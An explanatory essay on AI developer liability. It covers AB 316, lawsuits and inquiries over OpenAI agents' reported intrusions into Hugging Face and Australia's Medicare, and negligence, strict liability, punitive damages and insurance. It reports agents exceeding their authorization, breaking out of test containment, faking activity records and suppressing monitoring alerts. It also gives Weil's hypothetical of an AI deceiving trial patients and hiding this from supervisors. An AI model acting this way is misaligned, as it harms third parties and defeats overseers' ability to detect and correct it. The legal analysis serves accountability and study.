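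### Blaming the AI under AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under California law, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that the agents had chosen their own target.

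AB 316 bars developers from defending themselves by saying that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but it does not make developers automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim, such as a failure to take reasonable care. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that another party shares the fault or that it could not have foreseen the harm. Calo's point about the next incident weakens the argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

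The statute does not affect federal prosecutions. In a CFAA case, OpenAI would not need autonomy as a defence, because the prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended to gain access. It may be that no one did, partly because the agents acted autonomously.

### Lawsuits and inquiries after the breach

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action at that time. Two days later, according to AFP, he said on American television that the law had to be amended. His quoted words were milder. He asked regulators and policymakers to "think about the legal framework of this new kind of technology risk".

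A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then sued in its place, filing a complaint in San Francisco on 29 September, as California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports. LASST is suing under the state's equivalent of the CFAA and wants an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. The state law is broader than the CFAA because it also covers a person who causes the access. That describes OpenAI's role better than "accesses" does, but the statute still requires the defendant to act knowingly. LASST's own injury is also indirect. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

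On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued. His complaint avoids the question of criminal intent by alleging unfair and misleading business practices and a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers a community at large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. These were not 80 successful attacks. The state wants a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered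 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. No court had ruled on these claims when the state sued.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC had not announced any finding against either company.

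### Australia's answer to the Medicare breach

OpenAI took far longer to report the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the June incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that the response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

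The agent had broken no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but no court has tested that claim. The article also says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It promised compulsory incident reporting and a new AI regulator, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

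The review also asked officials to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, and the trial would focus on the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

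An offence of this kind would make people criminally liable for unintended harm caused by AI, much as manslaughter can for an unintended death on a shooting range. Australian ministers evidently thought this required new legislation rather than a broader interpretation of existing hacking laws.

### Whether "rogue AI" is the wrong diagnosis

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks talk of rogue AI has distracted regulators. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she attributes the breach to a company that disabled its own safeguards and built a faulty container. She argues that the story of models so capable that they fought their way out flatters OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and leads politicians to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large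 developers to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability to third parties and security standards for internal tests, none of which depends on believing that models are about to go rogue. She also warns that a bad regulatory system is hard to remove once in place, as with the cookie notices on websites.

Her point about the legal effect of the story is well supported. OpenAI has described the breach as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That alarming claim is also one a defence lawyer would want to make in a CFAA case. Bonta seems to have recognised this. When he announced the suit, he dismissed the "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", and his office called the breach "entirely foreseeable". A claim about carelessness is easier to win if the company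 looks like an ordinary firm that cut corners.

The best reply to Klonick is that careless containment and dangerous capability can coexist, and each makes the other worse. A gap in a test environment matters little if the model inside cannot find it. As models improve, the same human error does more damage, so regulators need to consider what a model can do as well as how it is contained. California's complaint alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. A duty to be able to stop a run quickly would have been useful then. The Kill Switch bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, as Klonick proposes. Her remedies still look like the better place to start, because they would have applied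 before the July breach.

### From five data sets to the control case

The 2026 incidents make part of the argument about loss of control much less speculative. Agents went outside their authorization while working on a hacking test and on a question about health spending, so this can happen without a malicious user or an exotic task. The intrusions could also go unnoticed, as two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected them. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

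But people regained control each time, and the losses were modest. Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could keep running despite determined efforts to stop it, or do enough damage to threaten human survival. They were also easy cases for the law, because the defendant was a known company with money, a San Francisco address and a reputation to protect, and it admitted the agents were its own.

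California could also still ask for a useful order, even though it sued four months after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face ended, because OpenAI controls the computers on which it tests its models. If an agent had copied itself to machines outside OpenAI's control, a judge could have ordered the company to stop it, but the company might not have been able to comply.

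## Proving a damages claim against an AI developer

Unlike a prosecutor, someone suing for negligence in the Hugging Face case would not have to find a person who intended the break-in, because negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

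### What a victim would have to prove

People whose activities create a foreseeable risk of physical injury ordinarily owe a **duty** to take care. If the power company lost control of its agent and the agent caused a blackout, a patient whose ventilator stopped at home could probably show that the company, and perhaps the developer, owed her a duty. Negligence law compensates purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, so a restaurant that lost only a night's income might get nothing. Hugging Face's loss, mostly the cost of its response, looks more like the restaurant's.

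In the weapon case, the victims are dead or ill, but someone other than the developer attacked them. American courts are wary of holding a business liable for its customers' misconduct. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. A judge can end such a case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care. Some people in the AI industry want that result for models in general. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that developers should be liable only for specific applications, not for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible, but he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty, since nobody can foresee or insure against every misuse of a general-purpose model.

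To prove **breach**, the claimant must show what a careful developer would have done differently. In the control case, she might point to a leaky test environment or a slow response to an alarm. In the weapon case, she might point to weak safeguards, poor protection against theft of the model, or a decision to publish its parameters. The developer's statements would help her. OpenAI, for example, said in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point.

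Evidence about a particular user would be stronger still. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down, and that an employee restored it the next day. Police arrested him five months later, and prosecutors charged him with assault and communicating bomb threats. If a user with that history went on to build a weapon, the developer would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

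A developer that took all reasonable precautions would owe nothing, however many people died.

**Causation** requires proof that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. An attacker who used a model probably also used textbooks, and the evidence on how much models help beginners is mixed. The developer would also argue that the attacker's own decision broke the chain of causation, although courts often reject that argument when the defendant should have guarded against the crime. In the control case, the claimant would depend on records of what the agent did, and some of the agents at Hugging Face faked theirs. The claimant might also have sued the wrong defendant. If a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan thinks the university should pay, unless the developer had reason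 to distrust the university.

Finally, the claimant must prove **damage**. A near miss gives nobody a claim for compensation, even if it shows that a developer has been reckless. Losses from a disaster well short of an existential catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay.

### Why the dependence case contains no single wrong

Suppose the grid fails ten years after the power company's last engineer retired, and nobody left knows how to restart it by hand. Customers could sue over the blackout and might win by showing that a careful utility would have kept some engineers. But their claim would concern one night without power. It would not address how people had lost control of the grid, let alone of the economy.

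A claim for people's loss of influence over institutions as jobs are automated fails on duty, injury and causation. Nobody owes the public a general duty not to automate jobs. Losing influence is not a physical injury. The outcome would have been the same if any one firm had kept its staff, so no single firm's decision caused it.

Breach also poses a problem because courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same line of work do, and that changes as people come to rely on AI. Once most hospitals use a model that finds tumours better than doctors can, a hospital that refuses to use it may be negligent. Tort law could therefore speed up dependence on AI while serving its ordinary purpose of preventing accidents.

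### Products, explosives and employees

Products liability, which covers harm from defective products, is only partly strict, despite its reputation. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. The AI policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that since a 1998 *Restatement*, American courts have tended to judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, much as they would in a negligence case. Strict liability still applies to manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle from an otherwise sound batch. A model usually misbehaves because of how the developer trained it, which looks more like a design problem.

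Products liability also depends on someone selling or distributing a product. It would therefore exclude stolen models, many models that developers give away, and models that a company uses only internally, like the main one at Hugging Face. Even for models on sale, no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

A second alternative is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It could apply to internal models because it concerns what the defendant does, even if the defendant sells nothing. It would fit the weapon case poorly, since courts generally impose it on people who use dangerous things rather than on those who supply them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a handgun, an Oregon court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in misuse of the product. The control case looks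 more promising because a company that runs a hacking test with its models' safeguards lowered is carrying out the dangerous activity itself.

The most recent *Restatement* excludes activities in "common usage", and Ramakrishnan expects this exclusion to become a bigger obstacle as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities. For now only a few companies test such models, so a court could still treat the tests as uncommon.

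Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim money even though the model had only taught programming. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, wants governments to subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request. If a piece of code has a legitimate use but could also hurt someone, the developer would still have a strong reason to make its model refuse to write it.

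A narrower rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That answers the example of the programming teacher, but courts would have to distinguish, say, attacking a power grid unaided from finding flaws in complicated code. Ramakrishnan thinks they could do so only by considering how risky each capability is and how good the reasons are for releasing it, as they would under negligence anyway. This argument is less persuasive for the most extreme capabilities, which a legislature could list. Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what a careful developer would have done with a technology that few people outside AI companies understand.

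The remaining option is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An internal agent resembles an employee in some ways, so a court could hold OpenAI liable for the break-in regardless of how well it had built the test environment. But only a legal person can commit a tort, and in the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit called an AI assistant a tool. A court would also have to choose a standard for judging the agent's conduct, perhaps that of a careful human or of a typical model. In the weapon case, the model is helping the attacker, so if a court treated it as an employee, its employer would be the attacker rather than the developer.

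### Ramakrishnan's two changes to negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it can apply to any careless conduct, whether the harm comes from an internal test, a theft that better security would have prevented, an open release, or a decision to give a dangerous but properly working model to the wrong customer. It also lets a court consider benefits. Releasing a model that finds security flaws may help a few criminals but help many more defenders repair their systems, and a developer with good reasons for the release would not be liable.

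He sees two gaps in existing doctrine. One is that it leaves some obvious victims without any remedy. A developer's carelessness might lead its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, or its chatbot to have sexualised conversations with a child who then suffers severe distress. Neither victim has a physical injury, so the developer probably owed them no duty of care. The AI cannot be liable either.

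Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by borrowing from criminal law and from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate wrongs such as fraud and assault. Courts would ask whether the AI agent's behaviour would have broken one of those rules if the agent had been a person. If so, the developer had a duty to take reasonable care to prevent it. Nobody at the company has to have intended anything, which avoids the need to prove intent that makes a hacking prosecution so difficult. A human who did what the agents did at Hugging Face would have committed a crime, so OpenAI would owe compensation if it had been careless, even though the loss was financial. However, Ramakrishnan words the duty in terms of "releasing" agents, so a court would have to extend it to cover a test inside the company.

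Claimants already use a related argument called negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as proof of carelessness. In four of the suits against OpenAI listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the claimants rely on California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide, and one of the four suits also cites manslaughter. These claimants must show that OpenAI itself broke the criminal law, whereas Ramakrishnan's proposal would require them to show only that its model behaved as a criminal would.

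The other gap is in proving breach. Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic man that he is right to think his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Her family could probably find evidence that the developer had been careless, but the search would be expensive and the result uncertain, so some families would settle cheaply or never sue. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which clearly wrongful behaviour by a model is enough to take the question of breach to a jury. The claimant would still have to prove causation and damage.

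He offers several ways to define a malfunction. It could be behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or that the developer specifically meant to prevent. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of products liability. In the mild version of the doctrine, jurors may infer carelessness from the malfunction but don't have to. In the stronger version, the developer must prove that it was careful.

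The Hugging Face break-in would count as a malfunction under any of these definitions. The weapon case is less clear. A model that gives instructions for making a virus unprompted has plainly malfunctioned, but one that answers someone convincingly posing as a vaccine researcher may have responded as it should to a real researcher.

### Extending the law or making it

Ramakrishnan describes his malfunction doctrine as a moderately creative extension of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". An English court applied this principle in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man. The court let him recover damages without proof of what had gone wrong inside, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

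The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because warehouse owners know how to keep barrels indoors and AI developers do not yet know how to make their models behave reliably. If a careful company's agents might also break into other people's computers, a break-in alone is poor evidence of carelessness. OpenAI made a similar point when it told California that every major laboratory had found the same problem. A claimant could answer that a company unable to control its model should not have left it a way to reach the internet. That seems like a fair question for a jury, so the mild version of the doctrine is a reasonable extension of existing law. The version that makes the developer prove it was careful goes further and might in practice come close to strict liability.

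The borrowed duty is new law because Ramakrishnan would make developers liable where nobody currently is. Courts have deliberately kept liability for purely financial and emotional harm narrow, partly because such losses can spread without limit. American judges created much of modern products liability in the same way, so the duty's novelty does not make it illegitimate, but each state's courts would have to adopt it separately.

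The borrowed duty matters less for existential risk than it first appears, because a catastrophe would kill and injure people, and the ordinary duty already covers those harms. It would be most useful after small intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, where it would make developers pay damages for early failures of control while the losses are still small.

### How courts have treated chatbot suits

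So far, claimants have mostly sued over conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia brought the first major case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She blamed his obsessive use of chatbots made by the start-up Character.AI, and sued both the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case go ahead. As Dupré reports in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, the companies argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Conway replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

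Commentators disagree about what the judge in Garcia's case decided on products liability. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she found that the chatbot was a product for these claims because Garcia was complaining about specific design features. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reads the order in much the same way and mentions the lack of age checks as one such feature. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The disagreement may arise partly because the judge was rejecting a motion to dismiss, which meant deciding only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

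The main rulings in 2026 were procedural. In February a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits in which users and families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the court agrees that it is a service, the product liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, considered the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg let Soelberg's estate sue in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

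A California case about social media may matter for claims against AI developers. In June 2026 a judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child. The companies had relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of the content on it. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content helps claims about addictive or flattering chatbots. It helps less when a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, because the content itself is dangerous and a victim would have to argue that the missing safeguards were the design flaw.

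Some claimants are relying on AB 316, a California statute that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* reports on the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after allegedly taking advice from ChatGPT. Their lawyers argue that the statute makes OpenAI liable if its product caused the harm, however "independent, willful, spiteful, uncontrolled" the product may be. This overstates the statute, which only removes the autonomy defence.

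The suits closest to the weapon case concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, alleges that the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning violence. The family argues that OpenAI should have designed the chatbot to alert a person, according to FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT*. In another of the suits, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the accused gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The claimants amended several complaints,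 and on 25 November OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

If the court accepts the argument about factual information, developers will cite the ruling in any future weapon case, since published science contains much of what an attacker would want to know. A ruling for the families would help later victims less, because it might depend on a long record of alarming conversations, which someone patiently building a weapon could avoid leaving.

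*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer law on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

### Ball's case for contracts

Ball accepts that tort law probably applies to AI already, which worries him. Judges, juries and scholars built the modern liability system largely without a vote, and he compares its results to a casino in which a few lucky claimants win large sums. He also argues that American innovation has flourished where the law limited liability, as with Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Ramakrishnan agrees about vaccines, but blames strict products liability in particular and thinks negligence leaves judges more room to protect useful products.

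Ball suggests replacing lawsuits with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for the developer and its business customers. A florist who uses an agent for routine paperwork might get generous cover from the developer, while a hospital would bear more of the risk itself. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims.

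A reader of the essay pointed out that this leaves out people who are injured but have no contract with the developer, and they are central to the argument over liability. Ball suggests that the contracts could compensate these bystanders, but bystanders would not help negotiate them, and the shield would take away their right to sue. Nearly all the victims in the control case and the weapon case would be bystanders.

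Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that his contracts would be unsuitable for catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic that began with a drug company's AI-assisted research. He doubts that tort liability would do much better, because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. For these risks he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed specifically at preventing catastrophes. Ramakrishnan is confident in negligence law, but he also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs, partly because the threat of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating their own models.

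## Testing whether damages can deter a harm too large to pay for

A claimant who proves every part of a negligence case can still collect no more than the defendant's assets and insurance will cover. That is usually enough after a road accident. But a model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause more harm than any company could pay for, and its developer would know this when deciding how much to spend on safety.

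### Why a company can ignore a loss it cannot pay

Economists treat liability as a way of putting a price on risk. A company that profits from a dangerous activity while others bear the danger will tend to take too many risks. If it has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $1 million loss is an expected harm of $10,000.

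This reasoning fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion), so society should want the precaution. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $0.5 billion. A developer that cares only about money will not spend $1 billion to do that.

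Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, argues in an essay for Noema magazine that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster gets. The developer's calculations would be the same for a possible harm of $100 trillion as for one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Extinction would leave no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it. The company's managers would die too, which gives them some reason for caution. In the AXRP podcast interview *28 – Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), Weil replies that this reason is weaker than the loss of eight billion people and all future civilization would warrant.

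### Whether negligence gives a better incentive

The example assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better for harms this large, because a careful company might owe nothing. Without the precaution, the developer has a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If it takes the precaution and can rely on a court to find that it was careful, it expects to lose nothing. The precaution then saves the developer an expected $1 billion, which equals its cost, while under strict liability it saves half that.

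Ramakrishnan also imagines a company with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose among three safety regimes. The costs and risks in this table are his, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the company's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
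| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced regime if it were confident that a court would accept this as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. It would still not choose the comprehensive regime, even if that guaranteed it would avoid liability, because that regime costs $200 million and the basic one costs it only $60 million in total. So negligence reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the remaining problem is severe.

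He also expects a negligence rule to help the company's lawyers, who can tell managers that following the best safety practices gives some protection against ruin. They could not make that argument under strict liability.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the money earlier, from developers whose systems have caused harm they can afford to pay for. He would use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would have them award punitive damages even without malice or recklessness, whenever an AI system caused a modest harm in a way that suggested it could have caused an uninsurable one.

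In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

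His general formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S, appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the measure is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, the measure is 0.2. A patient whom the system deceived would therefore receive more than someone hurt by an ordinary software fault.

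Suppose a release creates $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm and a 1% chance of a smaller incident that would do $10 million of harm to a single victim. Suppose also that EP equals EA. The expected compensable harm is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. The victim's $10 million is 100 times that amount, so the punitive damages are 100 times $1 billion, or $100 billion. This is 10,000 times the victim's injury, but the developer had only a 1% chance of having to pay it. Its expected punitive damages before the release were therefore $1 billion, equal to the uninsurable harm it was risking.

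However, Weil defines CT as expected harm but later says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On the second reading, the victim would get $1 billion and the developer's expected bill would be only $10 million. The clinical trial example also uses the second reading, because the patients share $2 billion in total. That sum would make the developer bear the whole risk only if such an incident had been certain.

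Deterrence requires the first reading, but awards that large may again exceed what defendants can pay. The $100 billion developer creates $100 billion of expected uninsurable harm if it skips its precaution, and half that if it takes it. If a smaller incident were certain to come first, the developer could just about pay the award, and the precaution would save it $50 billion. If the chance of such an incident were 10%, the award should be $1 trillion without the precaution and $500 billion with it. Either award would take everything the developer has, so the precaution would save it nothing. Punitive damages can put the right price on a risk only if the expected uninsurable harm, divided by the chance of a smaller incident, is no more than the developer can pay.

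Juries would also have to estimate that harm. Weil's post suggests that expert evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to act that way. Small differences in the estimated probability would greatly change the damages. On AXRP, the interviewer says that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost $80 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance $8 billion.

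Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, since developers respond to the award they expect on average. This works only for awards that a developer can pay. Beyond that point the errors do not cancel out, because a developer pays less than it should when the jury's estimate is too low but may go bankrupt before paying the excess when the estimate is too high.

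### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

State courts created the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they could drop it, but they cannot change the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which the Supreme Court has read to forbid grossly excessive punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected a $2 million award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards above a "single-digit ratio" to compensation would be constitutional. The patients in Weil's clinical trial would get 200 times their compensation, and the victim in the $100 billion example would get 10,000 times hers.

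Weil says that some precedents support high multiples. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. TXO had tried to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties, and the main opinion considered how much the victim would have lost if the scheme had worked. Weil also wants courts to count harm that did not happen. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that potential harm counts only if it is harm to the claimant. Nearly everyone whom an AI catastrophe would kill would be outside the lawsuit.

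A statute would help, because the Court also compares a punitive award with the civil penalties that legislatures have authorised for similar conduct. Without a statute, a higher court would probably reduce damages that a judge awarded using Weil's formula.

### Dangers that give no affordable warning

Weil's remedy depends on a smaller incident first injuring somebody who can sue. The control case has already produced such incidents. Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the July breach and proved a loss of $5 million, and a jury had put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in a million. Punitive damages equal to the expected harm would be $10 million, only twice the compensation, which should satisfy the Supreme Court. If the jury had put the chance at one in 10,000, they would be $1 billion.

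A more capable system might give no such warning. Weil notes that the harm in the clinical trial example could have been much greater if the system had hidden its aims until it could pursue something more ambitious. In the weapon case, a failed attempt injures nobody, and the first successful one might be the catastrophe. The dependence case may never produce a compensable injury connected to the larger loss.

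Weil accepts that liability works badly if developers and their insurers are confident that warning incidents are unlikely. Developers could also try to prevent these incidents without reducing the underlying danger, for example by training a model out of the small deceptions that customers notice. The last part of the formula is supposed to discourage this by tying awards to the uninsurable risk. But a developer that eliminated all small incidents would never face a punitive award, however dangerous its systems were.

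A tax on risky training would apply even if no incident occurred. Weil thinks it would be hard to run because officials can't measure how much danger a particular laboratory decision adds, as they can measure carbon emissions. Juries would have to make the same kind of estimate, though they would at least have seen how one system failed.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that legislatures require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer would face a cost as soon as it released a model, even if its managers did not expect an accident, and the insurer would have its own reasons to be cautious. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the model. Weil admits that this requirement would partly regulate developers before any harm occurs.

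The insurance available is small compared with the danger. On AXRP, Weil says that policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His paper assumes that harms up to $1 trillion are insurable, but in the interview he suggests starting with a low limit and letting developers prove that they can buy more coverage. Harms below the insurable limit would lead to ordinary compensation, and the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

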